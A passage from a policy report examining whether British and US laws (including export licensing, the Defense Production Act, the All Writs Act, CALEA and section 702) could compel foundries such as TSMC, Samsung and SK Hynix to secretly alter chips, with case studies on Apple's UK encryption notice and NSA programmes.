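- If the company would break foreign law by doing the work abroad, it has a defence against the penalty for refusing. A company with its fabs in Taiwan or South Korea might be able to use this.

Before receiving an order to build a new capability, the company can also ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. They must give most weight to whether the order would create a systemic weakness. The assessment makes abuse less likely, but it also means more people know about the order.

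The two laws would give a government legal authority, impose a duty of secrecy, and provide some of the access and technical help that tampering requires. Tampering also requires a clever engineer who wants the plan to work, and the laws can't provide one.

### Britain's notice to Apple

The Apple case is a rare public test of one of these laws against a very large technology company. Apple offers an iCloud setting called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read that data even with a warrant.

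On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had demanded access to data under this protection anywhere in the world (Privacy International, *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*). The newspaper dated the order to January, so its existence stayed secret for about five weeks at most. Its exact terms are still secret. A government spokesperson described the notice as simply requiring Apple to "maintain the ability" to help the police and intelligence agencies (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

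Later that month Apple began withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from British users, but left it available elsewhere. The Record noted that the law would forbid Apple from confirming that a notice was the reason. Apple did state publicly that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. In Martin's reading, Apple effectively complied by removing the feature, since Apple can still read data under the ordinary iCloud settings.

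A foundry would find it harder to respond this way. Apple could give the British government access by publicly withdrawing its own product, so users knew what they had lost. If TSMC stopped making an Nvidia chip to avoid altering it, Nvidia would notice at once and the government would get no trojan.

A tampering order would have to stay hidden from other governments, because one that found out could press for the order to be narrowed, as the United States may have done with the British demand. President Trump compared that demand to "something that you hear about with China", and the US director of national intelligence ordered a legal review. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued another covering only British users. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* says the revision followed agreements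 with the United States.

The British government spent almost two years refusing to confirm what newspapers had reported. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, refused to hide the bare fact that Apple was suing, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025). In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, still allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that it held information about a notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Apple's first claim failed in October 2025 because circumstances had changed, and it brought another in 2026.

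On 19 November 2026, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They observed that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026). The tribunal also inferred that the government had authorised some of the press briefings about the notice (anoni.net, *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). So the officials who issue a secret order can reveal it even if the company's engineers keep it secret.

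The order's existence became public, but nobody has published the notice itself. Keeping only the details secret would help little if a government wanted to tamper with chips, because a customer who learned that TSMC had received such an order could examine its processors, warn others or look for another supplier. The case can't show how often secrecy fails, because any notice that never leaked would be missing from the public record.

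The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. In the first half of 2027, it expects to hear arguments on that question, including Apple's argument that the act doesn't let the government regulate the security services a company offers. As of 21 November 2026, new British users still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple has not set a deadline.

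## United States: licences for chipmaking tools, customers and shipments

The United States usually puts pressure on foreign chipmakers by controlling permissions they need. In 2020 it restricted their sales to Huawei. It now decides which chip designers TSMC and Samsung may serve without a licence, and which American tools TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix may bring into their plants in China. It also sets the tariffs on their chips. An official who wanted a chip altered could try to use any of these powers as a threat.

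### How a foundry decides whether it may ship a chip

The current rules on customers grew out of the Sophgo affair, in which TSMC's dies reached Huawei through another Chinese firm. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) values the wafers involved at roughly $500 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded to the affair in January 2025 with a regulation that lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule.

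BIS had concluded that foundries couldn't always tell whether a chip was powerful enough to need a licence. Since 2023 it had told them to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer transistors were also powerful enough to need one. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and BIS added that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway. This is another reason to think TSMC would struggle to alter a chip without its designer's help.

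BIS therefore based the rule on facts that a foundry can check without understanding the design. TSMC has to work through these steps before it ships a processor:

1. TSMC looks at the manufacturing process. If a logic chip uses a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, TSMC must presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres.
2. TSMC looks at who designed the chip. The presumption lapses if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer counts as "authorised".
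3. If the designer has neither status, TSMC can estimate the number of transistors in the finished package. The presumption lapses if TSMC attests that there are fewer than 30 billion, provided that it does the packaging itself and does it outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo.
4. If another company does the packaging, that company can make the same attestation, but only if BIS has approved it.
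5. If the presumption still stands, TSMC must treat the chip as a restricted AI chip and get a licence wherever the rules require one.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS began with 33 approved designers. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and two are Taiwanese, MediaTek and Realtek. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can't apply.

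Authorised status is easier to get. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS. The status was meant to be temporary. After a deadline, a designer would have it for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS moved that deadline from April to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).

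TSMC can estimate the number of transistors on a die without knowing what its circuits do. It multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. If that number is 200 million, a phone processor of 110 square millimetres counts as 22 billion transistors, and an AI die of 800 square millimetres counts as 160 billion.

Foundries must also report to BIS every three months on the chips they make for authorised designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, lists the products and quantities sold, and includes a vetting form. The form includes questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

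These reports could help an American agency learn which small company is buying which chip. They would be much less useful for altering a chip, because the rule doesn't require design files. Chips from approved designers such as Nvidia don't have to appear in the reports.

### A rule that TSMC followed while its force was in doubt

For about eighteen months it was unclear whether foundries had to obey the January rule in full. The rule contained the presumption, but the accompanying worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued the same month. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a compliance guide from the think tank CSIS, describes the two rules as working together. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

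In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this announcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it effective. A Chinese front company in a third country might again be able to order advanced chips from TSMC. Nellis (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* that two other senators, a Republican and a Democrat, had already asked BIS to close a similar gap.

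The Government Accountability Office, which does audits and legal reviews for Congress, took a different view. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office decided in May 2026 that an announcement suspending a whole regulation can itself be a rule that Congress may review. On this view, the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, wrote in August that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule since it took effect. If so, TSMC acted differently than it did in 2019, when it kept supplying Huawei until the law clearly required it to stop.

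TSMC had good reasons to be cautious. It faced a possible penalty over Sophgo, BIS might later have decided that the licence requirement had applied all along, and turning away a few doubtful customers cost it little. Moolenaar's statement, though not an audit, suggests that a company under investigation may do more than the law clearly requires. Officials could take advantage of that when making informal requests, at least requests to refuse an order.

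### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed the new regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the regulation.

Much of the rule concerns data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이, 2026), the new rule requires a licence when foundries and packaging companies export certain advanced chips to any country, unless the designer is approved or authorised. This requirement addresses the gap Warren described.

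The rule also stops some designers from relying on a transistor count. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that attestations no longer lift the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia and splitting an AI processor into dies small enough to pass. Korean firms lose business too, because six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

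For example, suppose a Chinese phone company that is not on the Entity List designs the 110-square-millimetre phone processor from the earlier example. TSMC makes it on an advanced process, and an approved company in Taiwan packages it.

On 18 November, TSMC had to presume that this was an AI chip. The second step did not help, because BIS would not have approved a Chinese designer. But the packaging company could attest that the chip counted as having 22 billion transistors, and TSMC could then ship it without a licence.

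On 19 November, the same attestation from the packaging company about the same chip no longer lifted the presumption, so TSMC needed a licence unless another exception applied.

The table shows what lifts the presumption for a chip of this size, depending on who designed it.

| Designer | Until 18 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | BIS approval | BIS approval |
| Small German firm with no foreign parent | Authorised status or a transistor count | Authorised status or a transistor count |
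| Singaporean firm | BIS approval or a transistor count | BIS approval only |
| Chinese firm | A transistor count | Neither, so the foundry needs a licence |

TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtained licences, according to two people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Chinese designers could generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to examine customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes more closely, even when an order came through a subsidiary in Europe or the United States.

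Samsung also paused some shipments. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, relays a Financial Times report that names Kunlun, the chip unit of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as affected customers in China. The pause covered only some of their chips, and nobody has confirmed its size. An industry source told the newspaper that Washington would probably license ordinary phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could badly disrupt production.

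TSMC put shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese chip designers on hold while it checked its compliance, according to a Nikkei report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Most of these details come from unnamed sources. TSMC confirmed only that it knew about the regulations and would comply. But the reports are consistent with one another and with TSMC's conduct in 2020. TSMC had three days' warning this time, compared with four months in 2020 to finish Huawei's orders.

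### What BIS could ask for in private

The foundry rules are public, but BIS can also send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular goods. The January 2025 rule made clear that BIS can do this for chips made abroad if the foreign direct product rule covers them. In November 2024 the press reported that BIS had sent TSMC such a letter that month to stop shipments of advanced AI chips to some Chinese customers.

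BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. Since the November rule, many more of TSMC's orders from China need one, so BIS has many more chances to set conditions or delay an application. Officials could hint, without putting it in writing, that a licence would come faster if TSMC helped with something else.

Congress can make it harder to keep such dealings secret. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind these rules, requires the Commerce Department to hand over "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations when the chair or senior opposition member of the relevant committee asks for it. Warren's letter cites this provision to request every is-informed letter, licence condition and quarterly foundry report since May 2025. Such a request would cover a written condition, though a spoken hint might leave no record to hand over.

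The statute also does not clearly let BIS demand an altered chip. It lets the agency regulate exports, re-exports and transfers, and take other actions needed to carry out the act. Only a very broad reading of the second power would cover secret changes to a chip's circuits, so a formal order would probably need a different law, one on compelled assistance. BIS could still use licensing decisions as an informal threat, and TSMC might find it hard to prove that a delay was a punishment.

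### Tools for the plants in China

The chipmakers depend more directly on American permission for their plants in China. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China. The restrictions could have stopped Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC from equipping their plants there, so BIS first gave them temporary permission to continue.

BIS then gave the plants validated end-user status, an authorisation that lets a named plant receive controlled tools without a licence for each shipment. Samsung's Xi'an plant and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant received it in 2023, and TSMC's Nanjing plant in 2024. SK Hynix's Dalian plant, which it bought from Intel, had similar status under Intel's name.

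In August 2025 BIS announced it would revoke the status of the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, including Dalian, at the end of the year. TSMC said a few days later that Nanjing would lose its status on the same date. BIS said it intended to grant licences for the plants to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year.

Before the deadline, the United States gave the companies annual licences for 2026 instead. The plants kept running, but the companies now had to reapply every year.

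An annual licence gives the US government more leverage than a permanent one. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory in China, and their fabs there constantly need spare parts and replacement machines. If BIS let a licence lapse, the plant would keep running at first, but its output and quality would suffer as machines wore out. Officials can apply this pressure by delaying a renewal, without revoking a licence or accusing the company of anything.

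In November 2026 a dispute linked chipmaking tools for the Dalian plant to a $45 billion investment in New York. The investment has no bearing on whether the tools are a risk to American security. If officials can make a licence for the tools depend on that investment, they could in principle make it depend on other favours too.

US officials could secure an investment much more easily than they could secure tampering. A company can announce an investment, shareholders can judge it and officials can see whether a factory goes up. If officials asked SK Hynix to alter its memory in return for tools, the company would have to do the work in secret, mostly in Korea, where it makes its HBM. The tool licence gives Washington leverage over the company's plants in China but no access to those in Korea.

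A threat to TSMC's Nanjing plant alone would be weaker than a threat to Samsung's or SK Hynix's Chinese plants, because Nanjing is only a small part of TSMC's capacity. Losing the plant would be expensive and embarrassing, but it would hardly affect TSMC's business with Nvidia or Apple.

### Tariffs, subsidies and promises to invest

Tariffs give the United States influence over chips made outside China too. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In January 2026 President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, but exempted many American uses, including data centres.

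At the same time, BIS made it easier to sell chips of that class to China. Licence applications had previously faced a presumption of denial, but BIS would now consider them case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) interprets the two measures as one strategy to keep an American lead in computing power while letting American companies sell more abroad.

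BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to certify that its sales to China won't take foundry capacity away from American customers. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, although it may test only a sample from each batch.

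The testing rule brings chips that TSMC made for Nvidia to the United States before they go to China. An American agency might get physical access to them there without involving TSMC. But the chips are finished by then, and changing a finished chip's circuits is much harder than changing the design beforehand. Chinese buyers also know that the chips have been in the United States. The rule therefore gives Washington a place to inspect chips but doesn't help it make a foundry alter them.

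The US government has also made trade agreements that reward companies for building in the United States. The table lists the main terms as the governments first announced them.

| | Taiwan, January 2026 | South Korea, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General tariff | 15% | 15% |
| Promised investment | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees from the government | $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding |
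| Tariffs on chips | Duty-free quotas for companies that build fabs in the United States | Terms no worse than those for a country with a comparable chip trade, in practice Taiwan |

Under the Taiwanese terms, a company building an American fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the Section 232 tariff. If TSMC were building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction. Once the plant was finished, the limit would fall to 1.5 times capacity, or 30,000 a month.

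Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has said the government wants a broad tariff on semiconductors, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. A broader tariff would make the exemptions more valuable. If officials could choose which companies qualified, they could use the exemptions much as they could use licences.

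But courts can strike down tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's general tariffs did not authorise them. The chip tariff rests on a separate law, Section 232, so the ruling left it in place. A company that gave in to a tariff threat might later find that the government never had the power to impose the tariff.

Withholding subsidies would be a weaker threat. Besides Samsung's award for Texas, the United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Arizona and SK Hynix up to $458 million for a packaging plant in Indiana. By March 2025 TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona, so its award covers at most about 4% of the total.

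In August 2025 the government converted subsidies for the American chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. According to press reports at the time, TSMC's executives discussed returning their company's subsidies if Washington asked for shares. TSMC could afford to do that, but it couldn't as easily do without its American machines, so export controls threaten it more than the loss of a subsidy.

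### What the chipmakers could do in return

The United States also depends on the companies it would be threatening. No other supplier could replace TSMC for Nvidia, AMD and Apple within a year or two, and Micron could not replace Samsung and SK Hynix in memory.

Washington's most powerful threat is hard to believe. BIS could in theory deny TSMC all American tools, parts and software, but TSMC's managers know that this would cut off the supply of processors to American AI companies and damage the industry that the export controls are supposed to protect.

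Smaller threats are more credible because carrying them out would cost TSMC money without stopping Nvidia's supply. The government could delay the Nanjing licence, demand a larger penalty over Sophgo or interpret a tariff quota strictly. The companies could also retaliate in small ways without admitting it. TSMC could move slowly on its next Arizona building, and SK Hynix could put off an investment.

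BIS has often avoided putting too much pressure on the companies. It gave designers eight more months to apply for approval, and it replaced the validated end-user status with annual licences before any plant had to close. Its list of approved designers lets most of the largest American customers continue as before. BIS may have had administrative reasons for some of these decisions, but each one also kept the foundries working.

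It would also matter whose chips were targeted. If Washington asked TSMC to alter Nvidia's chips, TSMC could warn Nvidia, which would have strong reason to go to Congress and the courts. A Chinese customer would have much less influence in Washington, and American companies might not object. TSMC would still have to worry that its other customers would find out and wonder whether their own chips had been altered.

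But the United States has now stopped many of the Chinese orders that it might have wanted to tamper with, and TSMC can't put a trojan in a Chinese AI processor it doesn't make. BIS would first have to license any altered chip sent to China, and a Chinese company that suddenly received permission for an advanced chip would have good reason to examine it closely.

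## United States: legal powers to compel a change to a chip

BIS's export powers don't clearly allow it to order a change to a chip, and no other US statute expressly authorises such an order. Four laws come closest: the Defense Production Act, the All Writs Act, a 1994 law on wiretapping, and a surveillance law known as section 702. Congress wrote them to speed up military supplies, help courts enforce their orders and collect communications. A government lawyer would have to stretch the meaning of any of them to cover a hardware trojan.

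### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform them before its other work. This power applies to "any person he finds to be capable of their performance", which would include the American plants of TSMC and Samsung. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual risks up to a year in prison.

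If the Pentagon needed 1,000 wafers of a radar chip, it could place a priority order with TSMC's Phoenix fab, which would have to make those wafers first even if that delayed Nvidia's. As the customer, the Pentagon could ask for any circuits it wanted in its own chips, but Title I of the Defense Production Act gives it no clear right to change the circuits in Nvidia's. The regulations also let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't normally supply, and TSMC doesn't normally supply secret changes to other customers' chips.

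Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". An aggressive lawyer might argue that the government could allocate a production line on the condition that the chips made there include a certain circuit. No court is known to have accepted this argument.

The Defense Production Act imposes no general duty of secrecy, although the government can classify a contract. The act protects companies from having to pay damages for complying with an order. The section containing this protection is among the few that don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

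The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government would therefore need some other law to take over the Phoenix fab and run it.

Most of the act could lapse within days. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), a draft section of a stopgap funding bill, would move the date to 11 December. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the stopgap became law on 2 September. If the final text kept that clause, Congress has until 11 December to renew the act. Congress missed such a deadline in October 2025, and the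 act's main powers lapsed until November.

A bipartisan bill would renew the act for five years but narrow Title I. The president could then use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

### The threat against Anthropic

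The government has threatened to use the act to make a technology company change a product. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, until that Friday to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies, but not to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement.

Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A defence consultant told Axios that the company could fight such an order in court by arguing that the act speeds up delivery of products already on sale, whereas the Pentagon wanted custom software.

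Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its model as essential (Security Management). There is no public sign that the Pentagon then invoked the act. In August, the Congressional Research Service reviewed recent uses of the act and mentioned minerals and energy, but no order to an AI company.

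The episode shows that senior officials are willing to read the act as giving the government power over a product's design. But the Pentagon wanted the changed product for its own use and would have known exactly what it was getting. The threat also became public on the day Hegseth made it.

In September 2021 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, asked semiconductor companies for data on their sales and inventories. Bloomberg reported that she was considering using the Defense Production Act to compel them to provide it if they didn't answer. TSMC responded by the deadline but said it had disclosed no data about individual customers.

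### The All Writs Act and the locked iPhone

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", as long as they follow the "usages and principles of law". A judge who has issued a search warrant can use the act to make a third party help carry it out. An order under the act can bind almost anyone within the court's jurisdiction, and the judge can seal it.

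The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let a judge order a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order imposed and whether the FBI needed the help.

The FBI tried to use this precedent against Apple in 2016. It had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of the attackers had used before the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, in which 14 people died. The phone was locked, and it might erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. On 16 February a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software for that phone which would do three things:

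- turn off the automatic erasure;
- let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand;
- remove the delays between guesses.

The FBI couldn't write the software itself because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed with a secret key. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It objected that the order would force it to build a product it considered dangerous, and that governments would soon ask for the same thing again.

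No court settled the argument. The day before the hearing in March, the Justice Department asked to postpone it because someone had offered another way into the phone. A week later it said the FBI had the data, and it dropped the case. In New York, another magistrate judge had already refused a similar request over a drug dealer's iPhone. He held that the government couldn't use the All Writs Act to get a power that Congress had considered and not granted. The government appealed but withdrew when someone supplied the passcode.

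An order against a foundry would be harder to defend than the one against Apple. Apple still controlled the software on the phone, while a foundry has no contact with a chip after shipping it. The FBI also had a particular phone and a warrant to search it. If TSMC altered a chip before anyone had bought it, there would usually be no search for the court to assist, and the change would affect every chip made from the same masks.

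A closer equivalent would be an order requiring Nvidia to sign altered firmware, the low-level software that a processor runs when it starts. Nvidia could in principle prepare such firmware for one suspect's processor. The order would go to Nvidia as the chip's designer and would not involve TSMC.

### The 1994 law on wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap when they have a court order. Regulators extended it to broadband and some internet calls in 2005.

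CALEA is the closest thing in US law to a requirement that hardware makers build in access. A manufacturer of "telecommunications transmission or switching equipment" must offer its phone company customers the features they need to comply with the law. They buy those features knowingly, so this isn't tampering. A foundry that only makes chips for another company's switch probably isn't covered.

CALEA doesn't authorise any law enforcement agency "to require any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations". This restriction covers demands on equipment manufacturers as well as phone companies.

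Lawyers disagree about how much this provision protects a company from other laws, because it limits only what CALEA itself authorises. In 2016 the government argued that it therefore didn't limit the All Writs Act. Apple argued that Congress had considered who must build in access and decided not to include companies like Apple. The New York magistrate judge agreed with Apple, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts. An intelligence agency could also argue that the limit applies only to law enforcement.

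### Surveillance directives under section 702

The government can act much more secretly under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of companies in the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence can direct an "electronic communication service provider" to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary". The company must help in a way that keeps the collection secret. The government pays the company for this help, and the company can't be sued for giving it.

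The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme's rules each year but doesn't approve each directive in advance. Companies can challenge a directive there, and the court can punish companies that refuse to comply. Yahoo resisted a demand under a similar, earlier law, but gave in after the government asked in 2008 for a fine of $250,000 a day. The public didn't learn about the threatened fine until 2014.

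Until 2024 the definition of a provider mainly covered phone companies, email services and businesses that store or process data for others. Congress then added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. The change followed a ruling that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for that type of company. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, warned that it could cover almost anyone with access to a router or a cable.

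A very literal reading of the new definition might include a foundry, because a processor is equipment that "may be used" to store communications, and TSMC has access to processors during production. But TSMC would also have to count as a "service provider", and it has no access to anyone's communications. To apply the definition to TSMC, the government would have to read it far more broadly than it promised Congress.

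Even if a foundry qualified, it's uncertain whether "assistance" includes altering a product. In 2017, ZDNet reported the government's answer to a question from Wyden about encryption. Officials believed they could issue a directive without the court's prior approval, but they had never asked the court to make a provider alter a product's encryption. That answer covers only the period before 2017 and excludes any company that complied without objecting.

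The 2024 law extended section 702 for two years, so it came up for renewal in April 2026. A lapse wouldn't immediately end existing directives, because transitional rules keep them valid until the court's yearly approval runs out.

### Orders served in Phoenix, Taylor and Hsinchu

The United States has more legal power over chip plants on its own soil than over those abroad. The table shows how the four laws apply to a US foundry and to one in Taiwan.

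| Law | Foundry in Arizona or Texas | Fab in Taiwan | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Must accept and prioritise government orders | No direct power | Only if the contract is classified |
| All Writs Act | Must give reasonable help with an existing court order | Only through a company the court has power over | A judge can seal the order |
| CALEA | Probably not covered | Not covered | None for the design requirements |
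| Section 702 | Covered only on a very wide reading | Very doubtful | Built into the directive |

Officials could serve an order on TSMC's American subsidiary in Phoenix, and a judge could fine it for disobeying. But the people who received the order might not be able to carry it out, because they would need Nvidia's design data and a new set of masks. If TSMC prepared those in Taiwan, the Phoenix managers would have to enlist colleagues there or deceive them. The altered dies would then go to Taiwan for packaging, where other staff would handle and test them.

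Samsung's position in Texas is similar, but it makes different products there. Tesla chose Samsung's new plant in Taylor to make its AI6 chip, in a $16.5 billion deal announced in July 2025. An American order could therefore target Tesla's processors, but couldn't easily target the HBM that Samsung makes in Korea. SK Hynix's planned packaging plant in Indiana would bring some HBM under American jurisdiction, though only after the memory dies had left the fab.

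US legal power is weakest over TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu, Taiwan. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A federal judge might claim power over TSMC's parent company because it does business in America, but US marshals couldn't enforce an order in a Taiwanese fab, so the judge could only punish the company through its American property and staff. That is the same kind of pressure as delaying a licence, with the added risk that TSMC would contest the order in court.

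If the US government wanted to alter an Nvidia processor, ordering Nvidia to do it would be simpler than ordering TSMC. Nvidia has its headquarters in California, and its engineers know what each circuit does. If Nvidia added a hidden circuit to the design file, TSMC would make it without knowing about the tampering. The same legal doubts would apply to an order to Nvidia, but the government would need to involve fewer companies and no foreign government. It would need a foundry's help mainly if it wanted to hide the change from Nvidia too.

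### The Sigint Enabling Project

A government can also ask or pay a company to help. The main evidence that the United States has done this with chips comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on them on 5 September 2013.

The documents include a budget request for the Sigint (signals intelligence) Enabling Project. The NSA described the project as working with American and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of their commercial products. The changes would let the agency get into systems that customers still believed were secure. The project had a 2013 budget of $254.9 million and had cost more than $800 million since 2011.

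One of the agency's goals for 2013 was to finish "enabling" certain encryption chips used in devices that protect private networks and web traffic. According to the *New York Times*, the agency had found ways into some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by secretly exploiting existing flaws. Only the first method would involve a company helping to tamper with chips.

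The newspaper also reported a case much closer to a targeted tampering order, citing an unnamed person familiar with the request. After the government learned that a foreign intelligence target had ordered new computer hardware, the American manufacturer agreed to insert a backdoor before shipping it. Nothing in that account suggests that a court or an agency compelled the manufacturer to do so.

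The published documents had the names of the chips removed. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Jacob Appelbaum, who had worked on the Snowden files as a journalist, wrote that Cavium, an American designer of network processors, was named in documents that are still unpublished. Marvell, which bought Cavium in 2018, denied building backdoors for any government.

The evidence that the NSA influenced a piece of software is stronger. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make a random-number generator the default in one of its products. Cryptographers had suspected since 2007 that whoever chose the generator's constants could predict its output, and so break the encryption that relied on it. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. The weakness later created a risk for the United States too. In 2015 the network company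 Juniper found that intruders had changed one of the constants in its version of the generator, which may have let another country use the same weakness.

The Snowden files also show that the NSA tampered with equipment without a manufacturer's help. A 2010 document describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding implants and sending it on. An agency that can do this has less reason to risk a formal order that a company might challenge or leak.

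The documents are strong evidence that the NSA had the money and the intention to get commercial products altered, and good evidence that some companies cooperated. They don't show that the agency used any of the four laws to force a company to change a chip. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix don't appear in the published ones. The documents are more than thirteen years old, so they can't show what the agency does now.

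### Location checks required by law

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require ways of locating exported AI chips, to stop smugglers from diverting them to China. Some buyers would regard such a feature as a kind of backdoor.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check a chip's location: inspecting the data centre, having the company vouch for it, or having the chip answer a signal, known as a ping. The ping can be timed. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip was not in Beijing, unless someone had stolen the key that identifies the chip.

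In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this when reporters asked.

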